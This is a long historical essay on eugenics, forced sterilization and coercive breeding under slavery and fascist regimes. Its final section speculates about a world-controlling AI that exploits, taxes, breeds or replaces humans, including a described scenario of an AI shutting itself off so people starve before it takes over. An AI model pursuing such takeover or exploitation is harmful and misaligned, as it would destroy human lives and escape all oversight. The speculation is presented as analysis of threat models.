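At the start, 1/q is 10, and each generation adds 1 to it. For the condition to affect 1 person in 1,000, q must fall to 0.0316, which makes 1/q about 32 and takes 22 generations. For 1 in 10,000, q must fall to 0.01, which makes 1/q 100 and takes 90 generations.

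| Generations in which no affected person has children | Affected people per 10,000 | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 83 | 17% |
| 2 | 69 | 31% |
| 3 | 59 | 41% |
| 10 | 25 | 75% |
| 22 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 | 99% |

The process slows because the share of faulty copies found in affected people equals q. Once the condition affects 1 person in 10,000, 99 percent of the faulty copies are in carriers, whom the policy does not reach.

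Punnett published this argument in 1917, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes his table, in which successive tenfold reductions in frequency take 22, 68 and 216 generations. Starting from an American estimate that 3 in 1,000 people were feeble-minded, Punnett calculated that reducing the proportion to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

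Opponents of sterilization were delighted with these figures, but Punnett was a committed eugenicist. He concluded that eugenicists needed to find the carriers and restrict their births too. At 3 cases per 1,000 people, the quick method would have meant restricting the births of about a tenth of the population, carriers who showed no sign of the condition.

Fisher replied in 1924. He accepted Punnett's assumptions for the sake of argument but focused on the beginning of the process instead of its end. If 1 person in 100 had the condition at the start, the first generation alone would reduce its frequency by 17.4 percent, and three generations would reduce it by more than 40 percent. Fisher thought a fall of this size in "public expenditure and personal misery" was well worth having. For a starting frequency of 3 per 1,000, he put the first generation's reduction at over 11 percent, though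 the formula gives about 10.

Punnett and Fisher agreed on the arithmetic. Punnett asked how long it would take to get rid of the condition, while Fisher asked how much good the policy would do for people who would live to see it. Fisher's question makes more sense for a government choosing a policy, but he counted only the benefit. On Punnett's assumptions, an affected person's child has the condition only if the other parent also passes on a faulty copy, which has probability q, or one in ten. So about nine in ten of the children whose births the policy prevented would not have had the condition.

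Fisher also rejected Punnett's assumptions. He argued that feeble-mindedness probably had several genetic causes, and that affected people tended to marry one another. All the children of two people with the same recessive condition have it, so sterilization would prevent more cases than Punnett had calculated. But Fisher's evidence for this came from the American psychologist Henry Goddard, and later researchers found that Goddard's family studies were full of bias and fabrication.

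Britain's Eugenics Society printed thousands of copies of Fisher's article for its campaign to legalize voluntary sterilization. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer version, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was harder than they assumed. Doctors who worked in institutions were unimpressed. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold said that only about one in twenty certified "defectives" had parents who were certified too, so sterilizing certified people could cut the next generation's cases by 5 percent at most.

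Tredgold's figure of 5 percent also tested the theory. If a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness in 1 person in 100, about 19 percent of affected people should have had at least one affected parent. Some affected parents may not have been certified, but the gap is large. By the end of 1930 the Society had dropped the 17 percent figure from its pamphlet. Its general secretary complained that Fisher had meant the figure only as an academic correction to Punnett and would not name one he thought achievable. The House of Commons rejected the Society's bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

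### How the laws chose people

American states passed sterilization laws while this argument was still going on. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York, wrote a model law for them to copy. Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"* reproduces the 1922 version. It provided for a State Eugenicist, who would investigate families and take cases to court. Either side could ask for a jury of six, and four votes were enough to have a person sterilized. Laughlin insisted that the law had no punitive purpose.

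His draft applied to any "potential parent of socially inadequate offspring". Someone qualified if at least a quarter of their possible children would probably be socially inadequate because of what they inherited from that parent, or if at least half would carry the genes for such a defect without necessarily showing it.

A healthy carrier of a recessive condition passes the gene to half of their children and so meets the second test. If feeble-mindedness had been the condition Punnett described, with 1 person in 100 affected, Laughlin's definition would have covered 19 percent of the population. Laughlin seems to have intended to include carriers, because he told the State Eugenicist to look for people who were normal themselves but carried defective qualities. No laboratory test could identify them, so officials would have had to rely on family histories.

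Laughlin's definition of social inadequacy had little to do with genes. It covered anyone who chronically failed to be a "useful member of the organized social life of the state", whatever the cause. His ten classes of such people included the feeble-minded, the insane and epileptics, but also people with tuberculosis, the blind, the deaf, orphans, the homeless and paupers. Being an orphan is not inherited in the way his theory required. He also stretched "heredity" to include poisons and infections that reached a child in the womb.

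He exempted people who could not support themselves because of youth, old age, a curable injury or a temporary illness, but only if their families looked after them adequately. Whether a frail old man counted as socially inadequate could therefore depend on whether his children could afford to look after him. Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* describes an earlier version from 1914 in which the connection with money was more explicit, because it applied to people whom the public supported, wholly or in part.

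Virginia adapted the model in 1924 and limited it to people in certain state institutions. Holmes (1927) describes the procedure in *Buck v. Bell*. The superintendent of an institution petitioned its board to sterilize an inmate with a hereditary form of insanity or "imbecility". The inmate could attend the hearing and appeal to the courts. Virginia's legislators thought that many of these people could leave and support themselves if they could not have children, so the operation would save the state money at once, whatever it did for later generations.

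The superintendent of the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen at the time of her trial and whose mother was already an inmate. Root reports in *Sterilized by the state* that the nephew of Buck's foster mother had raped her, and that her foster parents had her committed after she became pregnant. According to a Cato Institute account, the justice of the peace worked through a form with questions such as whether she took "proper notice of things", to which her foster parents answered no. He heard that her pregnancy was proof of "moral delinquency", and two doctors reported that she was feeble-minded.

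To show that the defect was hereditary, the state also needed evidence about her baby, Vivian. Arthur Estabrook, a eugenics researcher, testified that he had given Vivian the usual mental test for a child of six months and judged her below average. *Constitutional Faces* (Blackman, 2014) reproduces a photograph in which Vivian's foster grandmother seems to be holding a coin in front of Vivian's face while the baby looks past it. Vivian earned mostly B's in first grade, with an A for conduct, and made the honor roll before she died at eight.

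Holmes accepted as fact the lower court's finding that Buck would probably have "socially inadequate" children, without asking whether the diagnosis was correct. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Surgeons then cut Buck's fallopian tubes when she was twenty-one. According to WFAE, when a radio reporter asked her in 1980 whether she had been sad, she said yes, because she had wanted to have children.

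### What the categories measured

The definition of "feeble-minded" was social, although the word sounds like a medical diagnosis. *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, defined the condition as a mental defect from an early age that left a person unable to perform his duties "in the position of life to which he is born". By this standard, a man who could not manage an estate might be feeble-minded if he was born to own one but normal if he was born to work on it.

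Examiners found feeble-mindedness mostly among the poor. Duggan (1915), in *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences*, reviewed a book by Goddard and repeated its estimate that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feeble-minded. The estimate seemed to show that bad heredity caused poverty, but examiners were bound to find the two together if they treated poverty, or a pregnancy outside marriage, as a sign of feeble-mindedness.

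Family histories had the same weakness. A eugenicist named Lidbetter traced the relatives of paupers in East London and found that poverty ran in families. Fisher, a committed eugenicist himself, objected that Lidbetter had no control group and no way to separate heredity from environment. Poor parents pass on bad housing and little schooling as well as genes, so poverty would run in families even if genes had no effect on it.

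Other eugenicists raised doubts much earlier. Cain, in *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, summarizes an attack on the Eugenics Record Office, mainly by the Galton Laboratory in London, which Galton had founded to study heredity. David Heron accused the Americans of "fallacious methods of reasoning" and singled out their rule that weakness should marry strength. He argued that if mental defect really was recessive, such marriages would hide the gene in healthy-looking carriers in the next generation.

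In 1938 Penrose published a survey of patients at an institution in Colchester. He found many causes of intellectual disability, some genetic and some environmental, where earlier eugenicists had expected one. Some intellectual disabilities do come from a single recessive gene, as in phenylketonuria, which Penrose also studied. But "feeble-mindedness" as officials used the word was not a single inherited condition, so neither Punnett's 8,000 years nor Fisher's 17 percent described an effect the laws could have had.

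### Bad science and coercion

Holmes mentioned two arguments against sterilizing Buck. Her side seemed to argue that no circumstances could justify such an order, and it certainly argued that the grounds in her case did not. The second argument depends on facts about heredity and about Buck, and much of it has turned out to be correct. The first would hold even if Vivian had been severely disabled and the state's experts had been right about the cause.

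The scientific objection isn't enough on its own, because it makes eugenics look like a mistake that better research would have prevented. A single dominant gene causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the gene. If nobody with the gene had children, the disease would almost disappear within a generation, apart from new mutations. Symptoms usually begin in middle age, so a government that wanted this result would have to test healthy young people and sterilize those with the gene. Although its science would be sound, the government would be taking away, by force and permanently, a choice that most people consider theirs.

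Holmes answered that if the public could ask its best citizens to die in war, it could ask for a smaller sacrifice from people who already drained its strength. He also thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilization. The comparison is weak. The vaccination case he cited concerned a man who could refuse and pay a five-dollar fine, and a vaccine protects the person who receives it as well as the neighbors. Buck could not refuse sterilization and got no such benefit from it. Later Supreme Court decisions have almost entirely abandoned the ruling without expressly overturning it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Buck v. Bell*.

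For someone who thinks a large enough benefit can justify coercion, Punnett's table and the nine unaffected children in ten count heavily against sterilization, though Huntington's disease remains a hard case. People who think the state has no right to decide who may have children can reject coercion without these numbers. Better genetics also can't settle which traits are worth having. Penrose doubted that any group of experts could, since a trait that is a handicap in one environment may be useful in another.

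Objections to coercion do not apply to people who choose sterilization freely. Aylward and McGuire describe a Mr. H, who was born with deformed hands and feet and whose sixth child had nearly the same condition. He asked the Eugenics Society for help in 1930, and its members paid for his operation. Fisher said he supported sterilization only with the patient's consent.

But British eugenicists had begun their campaign with people whose ability to consent was in doubt, and opponents of the 1931 bill pointed this out. A government committee that included Fisher later recommended legalizing voluntary sterilization. Under its proposal, a parent or guardian could have consented instead if a doctor was not satisfied that the patient could give reasonable consent. The law would then have allowed the "voluntary" sterilization of people who had never agreed to it. Parliament never acted on the recommendation.

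## Hard cases and a test for telling the two apart

One person can want both more children, as slaveholders did, and children with different traits, as eugenicists did. The Virginia planter who forced Sam and Louisa Everett together cared about how big their babies were as well as how soon they were born. If many owners chose parents this way, American slavery was partly a program of breeding for traits, decades before Galton coined the word eugenics.

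### Darwin's exception

Charles Darwin thought almost nobody had ever done this to human beings. He distinguished two ways people change a breed of animal. In methodical selection, a breeder chooses mates with some standard in mind. In unconscious selection, people keep their most useful animals, and the breed changes without anyone planning it.

Darwin argued in *Descent of Man* that neither process had controlled human breeding for long. He wrote that no people had been so completely subjugated that their masters preserved individuals for being especially useful, and that no one had deliberately picked out men and women and matched them, "except in the well-known case of the Prussian grenadiers". The book was first published in 1871, six years after the United States abolished slavery.

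Frederick William I of Prussia, who reigned from 1713 to 1740, filled a regiment of grenadiers with extremely tall men. Darwin reports a claim, without vouching for it, that many tall men grew up in the villages where the grenadiers lived with their tall wives. The claim is plausible because height is strongly inherited.

The king got most of his giants by sending agents to recruit, buy or kidnap grown men from all over Europe. A grown man could join the regiment at once, while a tall couple's son would not be ready for about eighteen years and might turn out shorter than his father. Frederick William's successor broke up the regiment in 1740, so the king's interest in height lasted barely a generation.

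Darwin also mentions Sparta, where the law supposedly required officials to examine newborn children and leave the weak ones to die. Plutarch, the main source for this, wrote centuries later, and historians doubt him. In his account the officials examined the sons of citizens, not the children of the helots, the subject people who farmed the Spartans' land. Masters do not always want the most capable workers, and the Spartans may even have selected against ability among the helots. Thucydides reports that they once killed about 2,000 helots who had distinguished themselves in war, because such men seemed the likeliest to rebel.

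### What formerly enslaved people remembered

Djelid (2024), in *The master whished to reproduce*, collects many examples from the American South of the matching that Darwin thought had happened only in Prussia. Most come from interviews with formerly enslaved people that the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, held in the late 1930s. Charlotte Martin said her owner in Florida found raising people for sale profitable and "selected the strongest and best male and female slaves" to mate with each other. Carrie Davis remembered an owner in Alabama who wanted to mix his people with strong "stock" from another plantation and went about it as he would have with horses. When Willie McCullough's mother turned sixteen, her owner fetched a six-foot man from a nearby slaveholder and told her to marry him, although she hardly knew him.

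Owners also rejected some of the men women chose. One owner in Alabama, who thought light-skinned men were weaker than dark-skinned ones, would not let Sarah Porter marry Andy White. The couple ran away, married and had eleven children. A mistress in South Carolina told a girl to stop seeing a man she called an "ape", and said she would choose the girl's mate herself if the girl couldn't pick a better one. Benjamin Russell, who told the story, said women there "must breed good strong serviceable children".

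The testimony closest to eugenics comes from an unnamed person in Kentucky. According to this account, owners let only strong, healthy women have children, and often kept them from their husbands. They instead bred these women to a man kept for his physique, expecting a good price for his children. In most of the other stories, an owner decides which man to put with which woman. In this one, the owners also gave up the children that weaker women would have had. Djelid quotes the passage twice, the second time as if it described a plantation near another witness's home, so the two quotations count as one testimony.

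Djelid calls such practices "proto-eugenic" and argues that owners cared about both the quality and the quantity of the people they held. She also notes that eugenicists tried to prevent births among people they considered inferior, whereas slaveholders encouraged such births, provided that the children would be slaves.

Several of her cases are about numbers alone, or nearly so. Frederick Douglass described Edward Covey, a poor farmer who could afford only one enslaved woman, Caroline, and bought her "as a breeder". Covey hired a man named Bill Smith and locked him up with Caroline every night until she became pregnant. Douglass recorded that she had twins. Nothing in his account suggests that Covey chose either parent for any quality except the ability to have children.

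A case from Mississippi combines breeding for numbers with breeding for traits. Mollie Williams said that her father's owner, George, wanted to buy a couple to start his workforce but could afford only the man. His uncle, John Davenport, bought a woman whom George thought "big an' strengthy" and lent her to him. They agreed that her first child would belong to Davenport, the second to George, and so on. George had looked for strength in the mother, but he and his uncle divided the children by order of birth, as if all were worth the same.

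Owners themselves left little on paper. A rare exception is a damaged letter of 1817 to John Corlis of Bourbon County, Kentucky. The writer, whose initials were W.N.J., wanted "your man Charles and my woman brought together" and had offered $750. The letter is good evidence that slaveholders negotiated over couples, but in the lines Djelid quotes, W.N.J. gives no reason for wanting Charles in particular. W.N.J. may have admired his build, or may have had a woman of the right age and no man to put with her.

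Djelid suggests that this scarcity arose because owners wanted to keep such dealings from abolitionists or thought them too ordinary to write down, and because some papers have not survived. Her search was also narrower than she had planned. She explains in her thesis that the pandemic kept her out of American archives until the last months of her third year, when she worked at two in Kentucky.

The interviews have weaknesses too. Most of the people interviewed had been children under slavery, and many described what had happened to their parents. They were also speaking more than seventy years later, when Americans commonly talked about eugenics and most states had sterilization laws. The witness from Kentucky compared the owners' methods to the way farmers manage horses, cattle and dogs "today in order to improve the stock". That comparison might reflect how an owner thought in 1850, but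 the witness, or the interviewer who wrote the words down, might also have drawn it from the eugenics of 1937.

The livestock language was older than the 1930s, however. In an 1832 court case in Virginia, three sisters asked for a division of the people their late father had owned, and the proceedings called two of the enslaved women, Rachel and Pollina, "the original stock". The phrase meant that the family's other slaves were descended from these two, who had eleven children between them. It did not refer to the women's strength or health.

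Djelid finds little evidence for the "breeding farms" that abolitionists described, and concludes that owners mostly matched people unsystematically. Her thesis distinguishes the men and women whom owners singled out as "breeders" from the much larger number who felt a general pressure to have children. Darwin was therefore wrong that nobody outside Prussia had deliberately matched men and women. He may still have been right that no group of masters had done so for long enough, or widely enough, to change a people.

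The arithmetic of selection supports him on that. Children's inherited traits shift only if some people have many more children than others, but most enslaved women in the United States married early and had large families. One owner could affect the traits of children on one plantation. Luke Blackshear, whose owner in Alabama called him the "Giant Breeder", fathered 56 children. But the ban on importing captives and the Civil War were only about two generations apart, and most couples in those years had children whether or not the parents were strong.

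### A strong worker and a strong line

Almost every slaveholder would pay more for a strong person, and this explains much of the testimony about size and health. Simon Phillips said that when a man in Alabama wanted to marry a woman from another plantation, his owner would consider buying her only if she was strong and healthy. Such a woman would do more field work that year and was more likely to survive childbirth. The owner could want her for these reasons without considering what her children would inherit.

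Breeding a strong line is a different investment, because the return comes only when the children grow up. Suppose that about two-thirds of field hands produce within 10 percent of the average, and that the heritability of output is 0.3. An owner takes fathers only from the most productive seventh of the men, who do about 16 percent more work than the average man, and does not select the mothers. The parents taken together are 8 percent above average, so by the breeder's equation their children will be about 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 percent above it. The owner must wait some twenty-five years for these children to reach their prime. At 8 percent interest, the gain is worth

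2.4 / 1.08²⁵ = 2.4 / 6.85 = 0.35 percent

of a worker's output today. By contrast, an owner who buys one of those strong men gets the whole 16 percent, starting this year.

The result does not depend much on heritability. An owner who believed that children inherited all of their parents' advantage would expect a gain of 8 percent, but that would be worth only 1.2 percent today. Patience matters at least as much, since at 1 percent interest the original gain of 2.4 percent would still be worth 1.9 percent. Eugenicists, who said they were working for later generations, had a reason to value such gains that a planter in debt did not.

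In dollars the difference is just as large. By the economist Mourier's figures for 1840, a prime field hand produced about $90 a year, of which $70 was left after upkeep. A man who did 16 percent more work earned his owner an extra $14 a year. A grown child who did 2.4 percent more would earn an extra $2 a year and add about $18 to an adult price of $595. That $18 would be worth less than $2 at birth, after allowing for the children who died and for twenty years of interest at 8 percent.

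An owner could easily lose more than this gain by trying to get it. He paid nothing to choose among men he already owned, but he had to break up couples and force men and women on each other, and people resisted. If one man worth $595 ran away because of a forced match, the loss would cancel the expected gain from about 300 births.

Yet some owners did select parents. Some probably never did the calculation and treated people as they treated their horses. Others may have had a better reason than a stronger workforce in the distant future. So many enslaved children died in infancy that an owner who thought healthy parents had healthier babies could expect a benefit within the year. He would be choosing parents for a trait so that more children survived, which is breeding for numbers.

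Planters in Barbados seem to have pursued births without selecting parents. Weinbaum's *The Slave Episteme in Biocapitalism* summarizes the historian Hilary Beckles's finding that planters there deliberately promoted births from the late eighteenth century. They improved women's diets, reduced their work during pregnancy and paid them for live births. They also began recording births in their account books as capital gains, alongside the increase in cattle and horses. But Beckles found little evidence of selective breeding.

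### Governments, camps and chicken farms

Governments have also wanted more people and better people at the same time. Moses and Stone, in *Eugenics and Genocide*, complain that scholars have conflated eugenics with population policy in general. Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany show why the two need separating, since both regimes wanted a higher birth rate and gave money and honors to large families.

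In 1927 Mussolini announced that Italy, which then had about 40 million people, should have 60 million by the middle of the century. He thought a nation needed a large population to have an empire and any influence in Europe. His government taxed bachelors and gave tax relief to fathers of many children. The penal code of 1930 made it a crime to sterilize someone, even with their consent. For the first decade, at least, this was breeding for numbers, though for national power more than for labor. It had little success, as the birth rate kept falling for most of the 1930s. Traits mattered more to the regime from 1938, when its racial laws banned marriages between Jews and Italians whom it classed as "Aryan".

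German officials spoke of "quantitative" and "qualitative" population policy and wanted both. In June 1933 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, complained that Germans were having too few children. In the same speech he cited estimates that a fifth of the population had hereditary defects and should have no children. The state refused marriage loans to couples who failed a medical examination. It prosecuted abortion among healthy German women, but from 1935 it allowed abortion for women whom the hereditary health courts had ordered sterilized. Officials called a family with many children "rich in children" if they approved of the parents and an "asocial large family" if they did not.

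The two halves of German policy fit together because the regime wanted births only from the group it approved of. It bred for numbers within that group and used traits it believed were inherited to decide who belonged. A government that mainly wanted numbers would not have sterilized so many people while complaining of a shortage of births.

The regime's treatment of foreign workers is harder to classify, because it badly needed their labor. By 1944 more than seven million foreigners were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion, and nearly two million of them were women. At first officials sent pregnant women home. They largely stopped in late 1942, because they did not want to lose the workers and suspected some women of becoming pregnant to leave. In 1943 they began to permit abortions for Polish and Soviet women, and often pressed women to have them. If the father was German,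 or from another people the Nazis considered "Germanic", SS examiners judged whether the child was likely to be "racially valuable". If they thought so, they could forbid the abortion and have the child brought up as a German.

Officials put many of the other babies in homes where they died of hunger and neglect. At Velpke, in Lower Saxony, more than 80 infants died between May and December 1944. Erich Hilgenfeldt, who ran the Nazi welfare organization, visited a similar home in Austria in 1943 and wrote to Heinrich Himmler that the babies were getting too little milk to survive. He wrote that the authorities should not starve the children slowly if they did not want them to live, and had to feed them properly if they meant to use them as workers later.

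Hilgenfeldt had noticed that the homes made no sense as a way of breeding workers. Germany needed labor in 1943, and a baby born that year could not do a full day's work until the late 1950s. Each birth also took a woman away from her job for a while, and the baby consumed milk. The regime mostly did not want the children as future laborers, though one that expected to keep its empire for generations might have. It wanted the women's work immediately, and it wanted only those babies who passed a racial examination.

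Breeders of broilers, chickens raised for meat, pursue both aims and achieve them. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three kinds of chicken: a line not selected for growth since 1957, another not selected since 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks the birds weighed on average 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. All of them ate the same feed, so nearly all of the difference came from breeding. Over the same decades, the number of chickens raised for meat grew to tens of billions a year.

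The industry manages this by using different birds for the two tasks. A few companies breed for traits by keeping small pedigree flocks, measuring the birds and letting only the best reproduce. The descendants of those birds multiply over several generations until farms have enough parent birds to breed for numbers, producing broilers in huge quantities. The broilers go to slaughter at about six or seven weeks, before they are old enough to breed.

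Selection pays in chickens but seldom paid on plantations because of how long the gains take to arrive. An improvement in a pedigree flock reaches the broilers in about four years, so at 8 percent interest a gain of 2.4 percent is worth about 1.8 percent today, five times what it would be worth if it took twenty-five years. One selected bird can also have millions of broiler descendants.

Even so, the two aims conflict. Hens from fast-growing lines become too fat to lay well if they eat as much as they want, so farmers keep the parent birds hungry. Breeding companies also keep separate lines for the fathers and mothers of broilers, and select the mothers' lines for laying as well as growth.

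### Whether it was all one system of control

Some scholars object to treating slavery and eugenics as separate histories. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts saw certain prosecutions of Black women as punishment for having babies, and began to research where such policies came from, according to Penn Today's *Revisiting Killing the Black Body 20 Years Later*. In the resulting book, *Killing the Black Body* (1997), she argues that the domination of enslaved women's childbearing "laid the foundation for centuries of reproductive regulation" (quoted in *Chains of Slavery*).

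Roberts put the connection most directly in an interview with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, which the African American Policy Forum published as *Transcript from IMKC "What Slavery Engendered"* (AAPF, 2019). She said that slavery prepared the way for eugenics and for later government policies such as forced sterilization. Slaveholders forced Black women to have children, while later officials and doctors were more likely to prevent them from having any. Roberts sees in both the belief that someone other than Black women should control their childbearing. Her examples reach into the 1960s and 1970s, when doctors sterilized large numbers of women who relied on welfare. A disproportionate share of these women were Black, and some did not know they had been sterilized.

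The literary scholar Alys Weinbaum makes a related argument in *The Afterlife of Slavery and the Problem of Reproductive Freedom* (2013), which reads Octavia Butler's novels and stories as a continuous history of slavery, the eugenic order that followed it and today's fertility industry. In Butler's *Kindred*, a Black woman named Dana travels from 1976 to a plantation before the Civil War, where her ancestor Alice lives. Dana believes she will never exist unless Alice has a child by Rufus, the owner, and she helps Rufus get what he wants. Weinbaum points out that Dana and Rufus both need control over Alice's body, though critics usually treat Dana as a victim.

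*Hortense Spillers and the Ungendering of (Re)productive Racial Capitalism* (Weinbaum, 2024) extends the argument to economics. Weinbaum describes forced childbearing under slavery as the fullest example of a kind of exploitation that continues in the trade in human eggs and surrogate pregnancy. But she does not equate surrogates with enslaved women, and says elsewhere that she is tracing how an idea survived and changed.

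Much evidence supports this view. Virginia made slavery pass from mother to child in 1662 and passed its sterilization law in 1924. The governor signed that law on the same day as the Racial Integrity Act, which prohibited white people from marrying almost anyone with known nonwhite ancestry. In both periods lawmakers treated some women's childbearing as a matter for other people to decide. A woman who had no say in whether she became a mother may have cared little what the person in charge hoped to get from it.

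The view also explains a kind of cruelty that the slaveholder's financial calculations do not. *Chains of Slavery* quotes testimony that when white people whipped a pregnant woman, they dug a hole in the ground for her belly and made her lie face down over it, so that the blows would not hurt the child. The hole protected the owner's investment, but the whipping was about power over the woman. *Chains of Slavery* argues that owners similarly used rape as a weapon of terror as well as a way to add to their property.

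But a shared belief in control does not explain why the direction of control reversed. Someone who knew only that Virginia's lawmakers wanted to control Black women's childbearing could not have predicted whether they would demand more births or fewer. The reversal makes sense when we consider ownership. Before emancipation, a Black child in Virginia was usually worth money to a white owner, and afterward no white person could own the child. Djelid likewise argues that before the war, slaveholders had no use for free Black people and so saw no reason for them to have children.

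Eugenics also affected many people outside this history. Carrie Buck was white, and so were nearly all of the people sterilized in Nazi Germany. Their governments wanted to stop them from having children because of officials' beliefs about heredity and public expense, which a racial order that began with slavery can only partly explain.

Weinbaum's own account of slavery shows the difference in aims. She argues that the slave trade made children interchangeable, so buyers and sellers ignored a child's individual qualities unless they affected the price. A eugenicist could not treat children as interchangeable, because the program depended on some being better than others. The aims also differ in Butler's plot, where Rufus wants Alice herself and Dana wants one particular child, though the same coercion serves them both.

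### Two questions about a controller

A controller may have several motives, and they are hard to observe, but its response to unwanted births is easier to see. Asking what the controller does about a birth to parents who lack the trait, and about one more birth when labor is plentiful, separates the two aims fairly well.

Someone who breeds for numbers will accept a child of weak or short parents, perhaps with less enthusiasm, as long as the child is worth more than it costs to raise, while someone who breeds for traits will try to prevent the birth or at least will not encourage it. The question has to be about a child who meets that cost condition, because an average birth brought an owner so little in some years that he could have lost money on any child who was likely to be sickly. If he discouraged births among weak women for that reason, he was avoiding a bad investment and may have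 had no interest in heredity.

The question about plentiful labor gives the opposite result. An owner who wants workers will lose interest in births once he has enough workers and can't sell the rest. A eugenicist will still want children from approved parents, because he isn't trying to fill jobs. But labor has to be plentiful everywhere the controller can sell it. A surplus in Virginia alone was not enough while planters farther south were still buying.

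| Controller | A birth to parents who lack the trait | One more birth when labor is plentiful | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia slaveholder selling people south | Welcomes it if the child will pay its way | Loses interest once nobody is buying | Numbers, for labor and sale |
| Owners in the Kentucky testimony | Prevent it | Unknown | Probably traits |
| Fascist Italy before 1938 | Welcomes it | Still wants it | Numbers, for national power |
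| Nazi Germany, toward its own citizens | Prevents it | Still wants it from approved parents | Traits first, then numbers |
| Nazi Germany, toward foreign workers | Prevents it or lets the baby die | Wants it only if examiners approve, even when labor is scarce | Traits |
| Broiler industry | Keeps slow-growing birds out of the pedigree flock | Hatches fewer broilers but goes on selecting | Both, in different flocks |

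Italy's row shows that breeding for numbers is not always breeding for labor. Unemployment in Italy was high in the early 1930s, but Mussolini kept demanding births because he wanted a larger nation. A slaveholder and a dictator can both breed for numbers but react in opposite ways to a surplus of workers.

The Kentucky owners are hard to classify for another reason. They apparently gave up children that weaker women could have borne, which few slaveholders did, but we can't tell from the testimony whether those children would have been worth raising. For most of the other owners Djelid describes, the evidence doesn't show even that they gave up births. J.W. Whitefield said that slaveholders in North Carolina would reserve a healthy, robust boy for breeding, but that if he was "puny and sickly, they were not bothered about him." A eugenicist would have been concerned about a sickly boy, because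 he could grow up and have children. Whitefield's slaveholders seem to have left such boys alone, and any children the boys later had would have belonged to whoever owned the mother.

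## If the AI valued human labor

Suppose an AI that controls the world wants a great deal of work done, and people are able to do it. The comparison with slaveholders then suggests a short argument:

1. The AI wants work done.
2. Human beings can do some of that work.
3. More human beings would do more of it.
4. So the AI will breed people for numbers.

The fourth statement can be false even if the first three are true. Caribbean planters in 1750 would have agreed with the first three, but they bought enslaved adults because raising children cost more. The fourth statement follows only if people do the work with fewer resources than anything else the AI could use, counting everything it gives up to keep them. Each additional person must also produce more than their upkeep uses, and the AI must still need the work when a child born today is old enough to do it.

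These conditions would not matter to an AI whose goal was human labor itself. If a government trained an AI to keep as many people as possible in work, and the AI took this literally, robots could not replace workers, because only human work would count toward the goal. Such an AI would breed for numbers more single-mindedly than any planter. But that is a very particular goal. Planters wanted labor for what it produced, and an AI that wanted labor for the same reason would have to compare people with alternatives such as robots.

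### Thompson's taxing AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues in detail that a powerful AI would find people worth keeping. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. He then assumes away people's defenses one at a time.

Thompson first supposes that people can still punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity. The AI buys the zinc as long as people would lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it. Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their production to a rival that takes less, so the AI limits what it takes in order to keep them. If there is only one such AI and people have nowhere to go, it taxes them. It could take everything, but that would leave people little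 reason to keep producing.

Whether it taxes or takes everything depends on its patience. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s the smaller amount it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year by taxing. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit of next year's output is worth to the AI today. It taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose taking everything brings in 100 this year and 10 a year afterward, while taxing brings in 40 every year. The condition is then 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if it values next year's output at two-thirds or more of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

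Thompson finds some hope even if the AI has only one chance to take from people. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so people could produce only enough for themselves until it paid them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if the AI is shortsighted and people can neither credibly punish it nor escape to a rival.

But the model doesn't let the AI clear people off the land and produce the zinc with machines. The AI can trade with them, tax them, rob them or ignore them. Thompson mentions a self-sufficient AI only briefly, in his conclusion, where he suggests that people might bribe it to limit the harm it does them. He doesn't explain what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

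Allowing replacement changes the result, because the patience that keeps Thompson's AI from robbing people also makes replacing them a better investment. Suppose machines on the same land would bring in 50 a year, which is 10 more than the tax, but would cost 200 to set up. If δ is 0.9, an extra 10 every year is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 to the AI, so it keeps taxing people. If δ is 0.98, the same extra income is worth 500, so the AI replaces them.

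Thompson does not discuss births. Humanity is a single player in his model, and the number of people never changes. One could extend the model to cover births, since a ruler who takes a share of everyone's output has some reason to want more taxpayers. That reason would hold only while each additional person produced more than they consumed, and while machines could not make better use of the same resources.

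He writes that an AI that enslaved people would be a "rational slave-owner" and would give them food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract in the long run. He thinks its self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty. Caribbean planters are a counterexample, because they also had a long-term interest in their plantations' output but worked people to death while replacements were cheap.

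### Whether people could stay useful

The biophysicist Stock argues in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, that an AI would not need to enslave people because they already serve it willingly. They build its server farms, chip factories and power plants, and mine the rare earths it needs. Stock thinks an AI would prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet, so Earth has little to offer it except people and the materials they extract. He adds that people take few resources to maintain and might be useful as insurance against an unexpected crisis.

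Stock doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity, but he describes how it could. It would wait about 100 years while people mass-produced robots and trained them to do everything people now do. Then it would switch itself off without warning. Most people would starve within months, and the AI would restart and take over a world full of working machines.

Because the plan depends on robots, the usefulness Stock describes would end once they could replace human workers. Until then the AI would need those workers, and a child born in the first few decades could work for a whole career. But in Stock's story the AI does nothing to encourage births. People have children for their own reasons and build the machines that make later generations unnecessary.

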